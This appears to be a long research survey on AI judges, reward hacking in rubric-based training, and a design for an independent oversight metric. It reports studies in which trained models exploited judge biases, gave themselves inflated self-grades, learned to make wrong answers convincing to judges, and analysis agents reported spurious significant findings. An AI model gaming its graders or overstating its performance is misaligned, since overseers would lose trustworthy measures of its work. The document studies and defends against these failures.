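*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The judges' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so n_eff is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. At the same correlation, even a thousand judges couldn't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

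The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of those. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar data sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But finding the best judge requires correct labels, which a company may not have. Asking the judges to reason step by step made things worse, raising the correlation to 0.456.

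Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so people seemed to do better, but this comparison favours them. Human opinion defined the correct answer, so a misconception that most people share couldn't count as an error. The calculation also drew labels at random from everyone who had labelled an item, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

In September 2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reported a higher figure of 3.51 effective votes from ten judges, whose errors correlated at 0.206. These were five small open models, each with two different prompts, and their task was to pick the better of two answers. The higher figure doesn't mean that they made a better panel, as a comparison with newer models on 400 of the same answer pairs shows:

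| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

Ties count as wrong, which lowers the accuracy of the first panel's majority vote but explains only part of the difference. The effective number of votes measures how much a panel reduces the noise of its typical member, not how good that member is, so three excellent judges worth 1.41 votes can beat ten poor ones worth 3.75.

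Ignoring the correlation can still lead to false confidence. In simulated panels of 100 answer pairs, a test that treated every judge's vote as separate evidence sometimes found a significant difference between two systems when a test that counted each pair once did not. This happened in 28% of panels for one type of question and in 2% or fewer for others.

For a selection metric, the correlation between the grader's errors and the chooser's matters more than the correlation within the panel. Errors of frontier models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. A company whose system runs on one frontier model therefore might not gain much independence by using another company's frontier model as the grader. The correlation between frontier and open models was only 0.07, but the open models were wrong about a third of the time. The difference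 in error rates also explains some of that low correlation. If one judge errs on 11% of items and another on 34%, their errors can't correlate above 0.49, even if the weaker judge repeats every mistake the stronger one makes.

This seems to conflict with the preference leakage experiment, in which the judges' bias shrank quickly as the relationship became more distant, but the two may measure different things. A model can pick up a preference for certain formatting from its teacher, and an unrelated judge needn't share that preference. But a trick question can mislead models from every developer. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore reduce the effect of shared preferences more than it reduces shared mistakes.

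### Can AI judges replace people?

Researchers disagree about whether evaluations still need people. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz describes a spiral that begins when researchers show that an AI judge agrees with human assessors and start to rely on it. Developers then find that building the judge into their systems improves them, as re-sorting by UMBRELA did. As more systems contain the judge, its scores increasingly measure how closely a system imitates it, but nobody notices because the scores keep rising.

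*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an article on the same argument, adds that the usual safeguards can't stop this, because developers can build anything in the evaluator into the system too, for example by training the system against a whole panel of judges or many versions of a prompt. The article concludes that every evaluation cycle needs fresh human judgments of the current systems. It treats AI judges' scores as valid only for the kinds of systems on which people have recently checked those scores.

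Defenders of AI judges point to their agreement with people. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reviews studies in which AI judges did better than crowdworkers, and in which replacing human grades with AI ones left the ranking of search systems much the same (Kendall's τ of 0.8 or more). Microsoft has used language models to grade Bing's results since late 2022, and Balog and colleagues report that the models matched searchers' own feedback better than hired human labellers did. At TREC in 2024, the researchers who ran the AI judge UMBRELA also had people correct its grades and saw no clear benefit.

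An AI grader can rank systems much as human assessors do and still disagree with them about individual documents. Five research groups submitted 36 sets of automated relevance grades for TREC's 2025 evaluation. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that even the best of these agreed with the human assessors on only 30% to 34% of grades. Human assessors also disagree with one another, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic standard. Grading errors have little effect on the ranking when they are equally common in every system's results, because they largely cancel, as they did with the supplier reports.

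The judge's errors stop cancelling out when a system chooses documents because the judge scores them highly, which probably explains much of UMBRELA's growing disagreement with people after the re-sorting. The defenders' studies are good evidence about the systems they tested, but most of those systems didn't contain the judge, so the studies can't show how accurate it will be once developers have adopted it. Even without such adoption, τ depends heavily on which systems are compared. In Balog's 2020 data, Gemini 1.5 Pro's order of the six oracle rankings correlated with the human order at 0.87, but the correlation was only 0.14 across all 14 rankings.

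The mechanism behind Dietz's spiral clearly works, but there is less direct evidence that the spiral is already happening. Only a few of the real entries in 2024 contained an AI judge. The demonstration used the most extreme case, in which every system adopted exactly the grades that later scored it, and nobody has yet measured how far ordinary development has moved real leaderboards toward that extreme.

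Whether developers can copy a safeguard also depends on what they know. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Crucible, a system that writes reports. An AI judge checked each report against questions that people had written without AI help. When the researchers gave Crucible both the questions and the judge's prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. When Crucible had only the prompts, filtering out sentences that failed the judge's own check raised its citation score by 18% to 20%.

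Such scores would be hard to reach without a leak, so secrecy offers some protection. But Crucible guessed at least one of the hidden questions without help, so material written by people isn't automatically safe. The researchers didn't establish how much of the improvement was real. They compared only two reports by eye and disagreed about which had more relevant facts. One of them found the filtered report's citations more trustworthy.

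The argument that human judgment can't become part of a system is too strong, because developers already train models on human ratings, and a model can learn what people tend to approve. Fresh human judgments help mainly because people make them after the system is finished, so nobody could have tuned its output to them. A new AI judge could offer some of the same protection if its errors were unrelated to the system's, but the evidence on shared mistakes suggests that such a judge is hard to find among today's best models.

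People also have to make their judgments before they see the AI judge's verdict, or they may defer to it, as the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers did. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that the harm can spread to the judge itself if a company uses such people's corrections to improve it, because the judge is then trained to repeat its own mistakes as though people had endorsed them.

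Balog and colleagues argue that AI judges should help make better use of human assessors' limited time rather than replace them. Florian Dorner and colleagues, whom *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites, showed mathematically that when a judge is no more capable than the system it grades, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. If the supplier company would need experts to grade 400 reports for a precise enough estimate, such a judge could spare them at most 200.

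## Training experiments with a separate evaluation judge

Companies also train models on an AI judge's grades, which gives a model thousands of chances to discover what the judge overrates. For tasks without an answer key, such as medical advice, a common method is rubric-based reinforcement learning. Each question comes with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions when to see a doctor". The model writes several answers, an AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward is:

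reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the supplier company's rubric gives three points for assessing a supplier's debts and two for naming its competitors. A report that covers only the debts gets a reward of 3/5, or 0.6.

The training reward is a proxy score. To tell real improvement from reward hacking, researchers grade the same answers with a reference judge that takes no part in the training. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used this two-judge design in 2022 and found that the reference score rose and then fell while the training score kept rising.

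### A weak and a strong training judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a cheap, weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, changing only the judge. They checked both judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three developers. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

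Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't raise the rate, which makes the measure lenient towards the training judge.

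| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger models had the same problem. With the weak judge, the medical rate for models with 14 or 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The strong judge's steady rate of wrong credits may not be exploitation at all, although Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. By the panel's standard, this judge wrongly credited about 5% of all medical criteria before training, when the answers met roughly 30% of them, so about one in six of its credits was already wrong. The panel may also be no better at grading than the strong judge. On a separate set of medical answers that experts had marked, the strong judge scored 80.2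 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the weak judge scored 76.3.

The rise under the weak judge is better evidence, although the exploitation rate can also rise because real progress slows. For example, if 39 new credits are wrong and 61 are right early in training, and later 39 are wrong and 21 are right, the rate rises from 39% to 65% with the same number of wrong credits. But the researchers report that the number of wrong credits grew too. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

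HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gave a similar result. GPT-4.1 graded the medical models on 1,000 of the conversations.

| Training judge | Original model | Highest score | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.214 | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 |
| Strong | 0.214 | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 |

After step 200, the model trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its scores work out to 19%). It still scored well above its starting point, so on this benchmark it wouldn't meet Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking, which requires a fall below the base policy. The practical harm was that the researchers couldn't tell from the weak judge's score when to stop training.

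The two training judges also made similar kinds of mistakes. Each sometimes credited an answer that supplied only one of the two things a criterion asked for, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges. The panel may make some of the same mistakes, and the exploitation rate wouldn't count those.

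Another signal for when to stop training takes less compute and needs no second judge. The researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. A shrinking difference means that the model has learned to write as if the rubric were in its instructions. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But this signal depends on the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric has left something out.

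### A rubric that every judge shares

The panel was separate from the training judge but used the same rubric. To see whether that mattered, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's three models compare the original medical model with the one trained with the strong judge. Using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When asked about general quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Since the same three models made both comparisons, the reversal came from the change in what they were asked to judge rather than from differences between the judges.

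These are their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 9% was for things it should avoid, such as false claims. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. After training, the model met 43% of the "contain" criteria, up from 28%, and 50% of the "avoid" criteria, down from 52%. Its answers became almost three times as long.

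Suppose the supplier company's rubric gives 90 points for covering certain topics and 10 for making no false statements. A report that adds two topics worth 10 points each, with invented facts about both, gains 20 points and loses at most 10. Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will score it higher than the shorter, accurate report. Adding judges from other companies won't help, because they would all use the same rubric and their grades would share its error.

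However, the verdicts without the rubric aren't a neutral standard, because the judges were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The longer answers contained more false claims, but answers that met more of the "contain" criteria didn't have a larger share of false claims (the correlation was −0.01). No doctors or patients compared the two models' answers, so we can't tell how much worse the trained model was.

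The HealthBench scores have a milder version of the same problem. Physicians gave 22.5% of the weight to things an answer should avoid, and the trained model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.31. But when the panel's models rated answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, they gave the trained model a slightly lower overall rating (4.41, compared with 4.64), so the physicians' rubric may also miss some of what makes an answer good.

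Training with a stronger judge still helped when the evaluation used no rubric. Overall ratings fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science after training with the weak judge, but by 0.95 and 0.31 after training with the strong one. The company in the example would need to improve both its judge and its rubric.

### Can a fixed bias make the scores diverge?

In August 2026, Yang, Guo and colleagues found a larger divergence in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. On difficult HealthBench questions, the reference score peaked at 31% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

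Could the judges' biases explain this without any decline in quality? Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias can't, because it would shift a judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount. Let Qₜ be the average quality of the model's answers at step t, and let bₜ and cₜ be the average errors of the training judge and the reference judge on those answers. Then:

- training score = Qₜ + bₜ
- reference score = Qₜ + cₜ
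- difference = bₜ − cₜ

If both judges' average errors stay constant, their scores must rise and fall together, so a divergence means that at least one judge's average error has changed. Wahi uses the same idea when suggesting that researchers subtract the gap that existed before training, which removes any constant miscalibration.

The argument also applies to a judge that consistently understates differences. If one judge makes every improvement look half its real size, the gap between the scores can widen as the model improves, but both scores will still move in the same direction. One score rising while the other falls is therefore stronger evidence than a widening gap.

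But a judge can apply a fixed rule and still have an average error that changes, because training changes the answers. Suppose length has no effect on the quality of a supplier report, but the training judge always adds 0.5 to the score of a long report and the reference judge always deducts 0.2. If the system learns to write long reports, the scores diverge even though quality stays the same:

| | Before training | After training |
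|---|---|---|
| Share of long reports | 10% | 90% |
| True quality | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Training score | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Reference score | 0.48 | 0.32 |

If the reference judge instead rated long reports higher, its score would rise along with the training score, and the company would think quality had improved.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a bias. They rewarded a model with an ordinary AI judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words. They tried four features on each of two data sets. In six of the eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The bonus rule never changed, but the model learned to write answers that received the bonus. This didn't happen in the other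 two settings, perhaps because the model rarely produced the feature and so had little chance to learn that it raised the score.

The argument therefore holds only if training doesn't change how often the feature that biases the judge appears. This is true of features that training can't affect, such as the topic of the question, and of features that the model happens to write as often as before.

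A bias may be easiest to exploit when it favours something good answers tend to have anyway. On HealthBench, the model began exploiting two features at steps 68 and 91. Early in training, these had been about as common in good answers as in bad ones. It didn't begin exploiting a third feature, which had been less common in good answers, until step 460. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever features come with them. Across the six settings, models generally began exploiting a feature earlier when it was more closely associated with quality, although six runs are too few to establish a rule.

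In this experiment, the researchers knew which score was wrong because they had added the bonus themselves. Yang and colleagues can't be as certain, and they acknowledge that their test wouldn't rule out a reference judge whose errors change with the model's answers. They support their interpretation by noting that the answers became repetitive templates late in training. In science, every late answer reached the length limit. This makes a real decline plausible, but people would have to grade early and late answers to confirm it.

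They also tested a remedy: ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on any one of them. Late in training, this raised the reference score by up to 7 points. But they ran most settings only once, and the results varied considerably in the one setting they repeated. With a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, ignoring half the criteria gave a score of 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without the remedy. Some of the smaller gains could therefore be chance. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't repeat the four main runs in their study either.

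### Models that grade themselves

A model that sets its own reward doesn't need to find a flaw in the judge, because it can simply give itself full marks. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three arrangements:

1. An external score set the reward.
2. The model graded its own answers, but an external score still set the reward.
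3. The model's own grade was the reward.

The models follow the same steps in the second and third arrangements, so comparing these arrangements isolates the effect of the reward. In the third, always claiming a perfect grade earns more than grading honestly unless every answer is perfect.

On one-sentence news summaries, Llama's reward reached about 0.95 when it graded itself, but its external score was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the version trained on the external score. Self-grades exceeded the external score by 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't, so separating the grade from the reward reduced the inflation without removing it. Some of the 0.55 may reflect different scales, because the external score counts words shared with a reference summary and so gives a low score to a good summary in different words.

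In arithmetic and film review classification, where the right answer is clearer, self-grades were close to accuracy or below it when they didn't affect the reward. When the grades did affect the reward, Mistral still answered 75% of arithmetic questions correctly but also inflated its grades, so a model can learn a task and still overstate its performance.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a less direct form of self-grading, in which the model couldn't just output a high grade. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each school mathematics question and then judged, without an answer key, whether each was correct. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. To keep accuracy low, Zhou had the model answer without first reasoning at length.

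The share of test answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When answer keys replaced the model's verdicts as the reward, there was no such inflation. The training had made wrong answers more convincing, and not only to the model that wrote them. These are the shares of wrong answers that different judges accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
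|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Shared errors explain only part of the panel's failure. After training, 581 wrong answers passed all three judges, but about 497 would have passed even if the judges' errors had been independent, because each judge accepted so many. Training the model against all three judges at once didn't help. It raised the share of wrong answers accepted by a fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, from 56% to 85%, though that judge was not used in the reward.

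The problem was much smaller when the model was usually right. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, since the acceptance rate can't exceed 100%. When the model reasoned at length and started with 84% accuracy, the gap was only 9 points. With a Gemma model in place of Qwen, self-grading inflated the acceptance rate in three of five runs.

The judge could often have done better, since Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these mathematics problems when it worked independently. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer without having to commit to it first. Giving a first opinion didn't protect the freelancers who checked GPT-4's work, but they were working on difficult questions outside their expertise.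 On programming problems, committing first helped larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

### When the separate check fails

Some experiments keep the test questions or the reference judge out of training and still get a misleading result. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found such a result by accident while training models with different combinations of rewards. In one of 16 runs, accuracy on a set of short factual questions rose from about 5% to about 95%, starting around step 400. The questions were held out of training, but GPT-4o graded the answers in both training and testing.

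At the end of that run, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of answers correct in a sample of 150 questions. Su doesn't explain why this score is so much lower than the 95% on the training curve. Even so, only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the original model. GPT-4o had the reference answer each time and still accepted wrong answers. Grading the same answers five times gave almost the same result every time, so averaging repeated grades couldn't have removed the error.

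Su replaced the judge's instructions with simpler ones and hasn't seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new judge is safe, because the problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs. The new judge also grades both training and testing, so the model could exploit another flaw without the test revealing it.

A separate test judge may not be enough if the training judge learned from it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge to label about 164,000 examples, then trained smaller judges on them. Some smaller judges learned only to predict the reference judge's scores. Others also learned to reason before scoring, either by imitating its written reasoning or through trial and error. The researchers then used the smaller judges to train new models and the reference judge to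 grade the results. Agreement below is on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores only | 87.8 | fell behind the training score |
| 4B, reasoning by trial and error | 85.1 | fell behind |
| 8B, reasoning by trial and error | 86.0 | fell behind |
| 4B, imitating the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
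| 8B, imitating the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

Although the last two training judges look successful by the two-judge test, Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a model trained with the 4B judge and found that the outputs consistently misled the reference judge instead of helping the user. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times but could not stop this.

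The usual warning sign had disappeared because the training judge had become too similar to the reference judge. In the formula above, bₜ and cₜ rose together, so the difference between the scores couldn't show that both were wrong. Agreement between the judges on ordinary answers didn't predict whether a gap would appear. The 4B judges in the table have almost the same agreement (85.1 and 85.9), but only one produced a visible gap.

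A third judge, GPT-4.1, which had no part in training either of the others, didn't detect the problem. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, it scored the model at 89.6%, above the 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. GPT-4.1 and the reference judge both come from OpenAI, so they may share some errors. The misleading answers were less successful on the benchmark's harder prompts, where the model scored 39.1%. Models trained from two other starting points also scored lower on the benchmark.

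In both cases, a different kind of evidence exposed the problem. Su searched the answers for the correct one, and Liu and colleagues read what their model had written. Wahi describes a similar check on a system that changed only its instructions. A revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23% to 80%, but the system's precision in identifying defects, its actual task, didn't change.

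In both training failures, the score also rose steeply after hundreds of unremarkable steps. A company could have people read a sample of reports whenever this happens, although a sudden rise can also mean that the model has learned something useful. Reports are still worth reading when the score rises smoothly, because exploitation of the weak judge grew gradually in the medical experiment.

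## Building an oversight metric with an independent grader

An AI research agent receives a question, writes eight candidate reports, scores them and forwards one to human reviewers. The lab running the agent wants to know whether this selection step helps. Asking the reviewers isn't enough because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the errors that survive training on human approval are mostly the ones reviewers miss.

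Suppose the untrained agent's reports contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 74. If training removes each kind of error at the same rate that reviewers catch it, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. The reports are much better, but reviewers catch only 9 of the remaining 26 errors. If they assume they still catch 74%, they will conclude that they missed about 3 errors, when they actually missed 17. Choosing reports by a score that predicts approval could have a similar effect. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits Zhou's experiment, in which training made wrong answers more convincing to several judges.

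The laboratory therefore needs a different grader, which must see some reports that the reviewers never saw. The separate grader, the random comparison and the blinding described below have precedents in past research. The guessing test, the noise check and this form of the placebo chooser follow from the earlier algebra.

| Step | Error it prevents | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define quality and the analysis in advance | Picking the measure with the best result | The analysis finds nothing after someone shuffles the "forwarded" labels |
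| 2. Keep all eight reports | Judging the choice from the survivors | Every task has eight reports and eight scores on file |
| 3. Draw a comparison report at random from the eight | Crediting the chooser for a good pool | The drawn reports' average score matches the pool's |
| 4. Use a grader that the chooser has neither seen nor learned from | Shared flaws, exploitation of the grader | Training records show no link |
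| 5. Blind the grader | Grading the label | Graders can't guess which report the agent forwarded |
| 6. Measure shared error on questions with known answers | Mistaking a shared taste for quality | The grader overrates forwarded and random reports equally |
| 7. Run a placebo chooser that picks at random | Differences in handling, mistakes in the calculation | Its effect is close to zero |
| 8. Compute the gap that noise would cause | Mistaking luck for reward hacking | Forwarded reports get the grades that their scores predict |
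| 9. Report forwarded minus random, with its uncertainty | Mistaking chance for a finding | A second set of tasks gives a compatible result |

### Fixing the question and keeping the pool

For this agent, the laboratory might define quality as a correct conclusion supported by real evidence, and decide in advance how heavily a false claim counts. It should also choose its analysis method before anyone sees a grade, especially if an AI agent will run the analysis. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero. When asked for a compelling finding, the agents reported a statistically significant one 54% to 98% of the time, depending on the agent.

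If an agent has already analysed the data freely, a method from Gunsilius and colleagues can still correct its p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no effect. The method is to reset the agent, rerun it on random parts of the data, and count how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable. If it picks the analysis twice as often in those cases as it does overall, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%. But it takes many reruns and assumes that the way the agent chooses analyses is stable, so a laboratory with one planned comparison is better off fixing the analysis in advance.

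Rejected reports matter because readers can rarely tell from a finished report what the system passed over. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI systems that run experiments and write papers, asking each to pick the best of five candidate studies. They then reversed the candidates' scores on the test data and left the training and validation scores alone. One system, The AI Scientist v2, had never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, but now picked it 49% of the time. It was choosing largely by test results, which should play no part in the choice. An AI auditor that looked for this and three other flaws was right 51% of the time when it saw only the final paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

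A complete pool can still mislead if it contains junk. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports that one judge captured 21% of the possible gain when the candidates were similar, and 67% when the test included deliberately unhelpful answers. An agent that wrote one careful report and seven careless ones would also seem excellent at choosing. The laboratory should therefore keep the agent's method of generating candidates fixed, and publish the pool's average grade next to the selection effect.

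A stored pool also lets the laboratory test a new selection rule on the same reports. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) compares rules this way. With identical judge scores, one rule did 10 points worse than a simple majority vote, and another performed best of all the rules tested.

The comparison report should be drawn at random from all eight candidates, including the forwarded one. In about one task in eight, the draw will pick the forwarded report, and the difference for that task is zero. Dropping those tasks would overstate the selection effect by a seventh, because it would compare the forwarded report with the other seven instead of the whole pool.

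### Finding and blinding the grader

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, distinguish two separations that are easy to confuse. The test tasks must have played no part in selection, and the grader must not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided selection. They reviewed 90 studies whose authors described their AI systems as self-improving. By their count, 60% used separate tasks, though the figure was 45% in a random sample that people coded.

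A grader's training data can undermine either separation. *Merit or networks?* (2026) uses an AI evaluator to study whether the quality of economics papers determines which journals publish them. Of the 6,208 papers the evaluator scored, 42 had been in its training data, and removing them weakened the estimated effect of quality by only 3.6%. But removing papers can't fix another problem, which the paper acknowledges: the evaluator's training used journal rankings as the measure of quality, so using its scores to explain publication is partly circular. In the laboratory's case, an AI judge trained on the reviewers' past approvals would have the same problem even if none of the agent's reports were in its training data.

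A better grader would be a group of specialists who rerun a report's main analysis and look up its sources. They can make mistakes too, but the agent hasn't been trained on what persuades them. They should work from copies without scores, file names or any other sign of the agent's choice.

Even meaningless labels can influence an AI judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges compared two answers by the same language model, with labels that attributed one of them to a different kind of system. With an ordinary prompt, four of the five judges shifted their verdicts towards the side the labels favoured, by 18 to 49 percentage points. One prompting method almost eliminated the shift, but removing the labels is simpler.

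To check for leaked clues, the laboratory can ask graders, after they have finished, which report in each pair the agent forwarded. With about 350 pairs of different reports, random guessing would rarely produce more than 55% correct answers. A higher rate isn't proof of a leak, because graders who expect the agent to choose well will name the report they thought was better, so a cleaner test uses only pairs that got equal grades.

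The laboratory can also estimate how much a leak raises the metric. Suppose an experiment with randomly assigned labels shows that believing a report was the agent's choice adds 0.5 to its grade. If graders guess correctly 60% of the time, they believe this of 60% of forwarded reports and 40% of comparison reports. The leak then adds at most about 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.1, to the metric.

### Known answers and a placebo

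Blind specialists may still share some of the agent's tastes, and the laboratory can measure how much this matters only by using questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking these from research that finished after the agent's training data ends, or from tasks that experts can check easily but non-experts can't. The agent writes eight reports on each question as usual, and the grader assesses the forwarded and random ones without seeing the answer. Someone who knows the answer then works out the grader's error on each report. If the grader overrates forwarded reports by 0.3 on average and random ones by 0.1, shared error adds 0.2 to the metric.

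This estimate is the best evidence available, but it applies to the other tasks only if the agent and the grader make similar errors on them. They might not if, for example, finished research is easier to assess than open questions.

Known answers are also a better basis for choosing an AI grader than agreement with human reviewers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners scored the same disputed Thai bar exam answer at 1, 7 and 8 points. An AI judge that shared the strict examiner's reading would agree poorly with the panel's average, so anyone selecting judges by that agreement would reject it. If the reviewers of the agent's reports share a blind spot, selecting graders by agreement with them would remove the graders that don't have it.

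The placebo chooser tests whether the procedure around the grading biases the metric. On some tasks, the laboratory replaces the agent's pick with a random one from the same eight reports and formats, names and delivers it in the same way. Neither the graders nor the staff who handle the reports know which tasks these are. The metric on these tasks should be zero, apart from sampling error. If graders add half a point to any report they recognise as the agent's choice, it will be up to 0.5. The placebo can't reveal a preference for long reports that the agent and graders share, because random picks are no longer than average. Only 17 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed had a control of this general kind, such as a run with shuffled feedback.

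The grader needs a placebo test too. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of identical answers, which should always tie. Two judges declared a tie on all 102 pairs under both prompts tested. Yet with the stricter prompt, one of them picked the better of two different answers only 59% of the time, counting ties as misses. A judge that always declared a tie would pass the placebo test, so the laboratory also needs evidence that its grader can recognise a bad report. It could plant a false conclusion in some reports and see whether their grades fall. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise in which one team hides errors in research papers and another tries to find them.

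### The numbers for 400 tasks

Suppose the laboratory runs 400 tasks, and grades for reports on the same question have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two grades has a variance of 2, so its average over 400 tasks has a standard error of √(2/400), or about 0.07. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors to reach significance 80% of the time, which here is 0.2 in either direction. With error-free grades, a perfect chooser would gain 1.42 by choosing from eight reports, so the laboratory could detect a chooser that captured about a seventh of that gain.

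Taking both reports from the same task can make the comparison much more precise. In the main test in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. If the same were true here, comparing forwarded reports from some tasks with random reports from others would double the standard error to about 0.14 for a similar number of gradings.

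Grading all eight reports on every task would take about four times as many gradings and reduce the standard error to 0.05. Using the same number of gradings on two reports from each of 1,600 tasks would reduce it to about 0.035, so adding tasks is better unless running the agent is expensive.

Because of regression to the mean, forwarded reports will have a larger lead in the agent's own scores than in the independent grades, even if nothing is wrong. The laboratory can estimate the expected difference by measuring how much the independent grade rises, on average, for each extra point of the agent's score in the comparison reports. If it rises by half a point and forwarded reports lead by two points in score, they should lead by about one point in grade. A much smaller lead in grade would suggest that the agent's highest scores are less trustworthy than the rest, and people should read the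 reports that received them.

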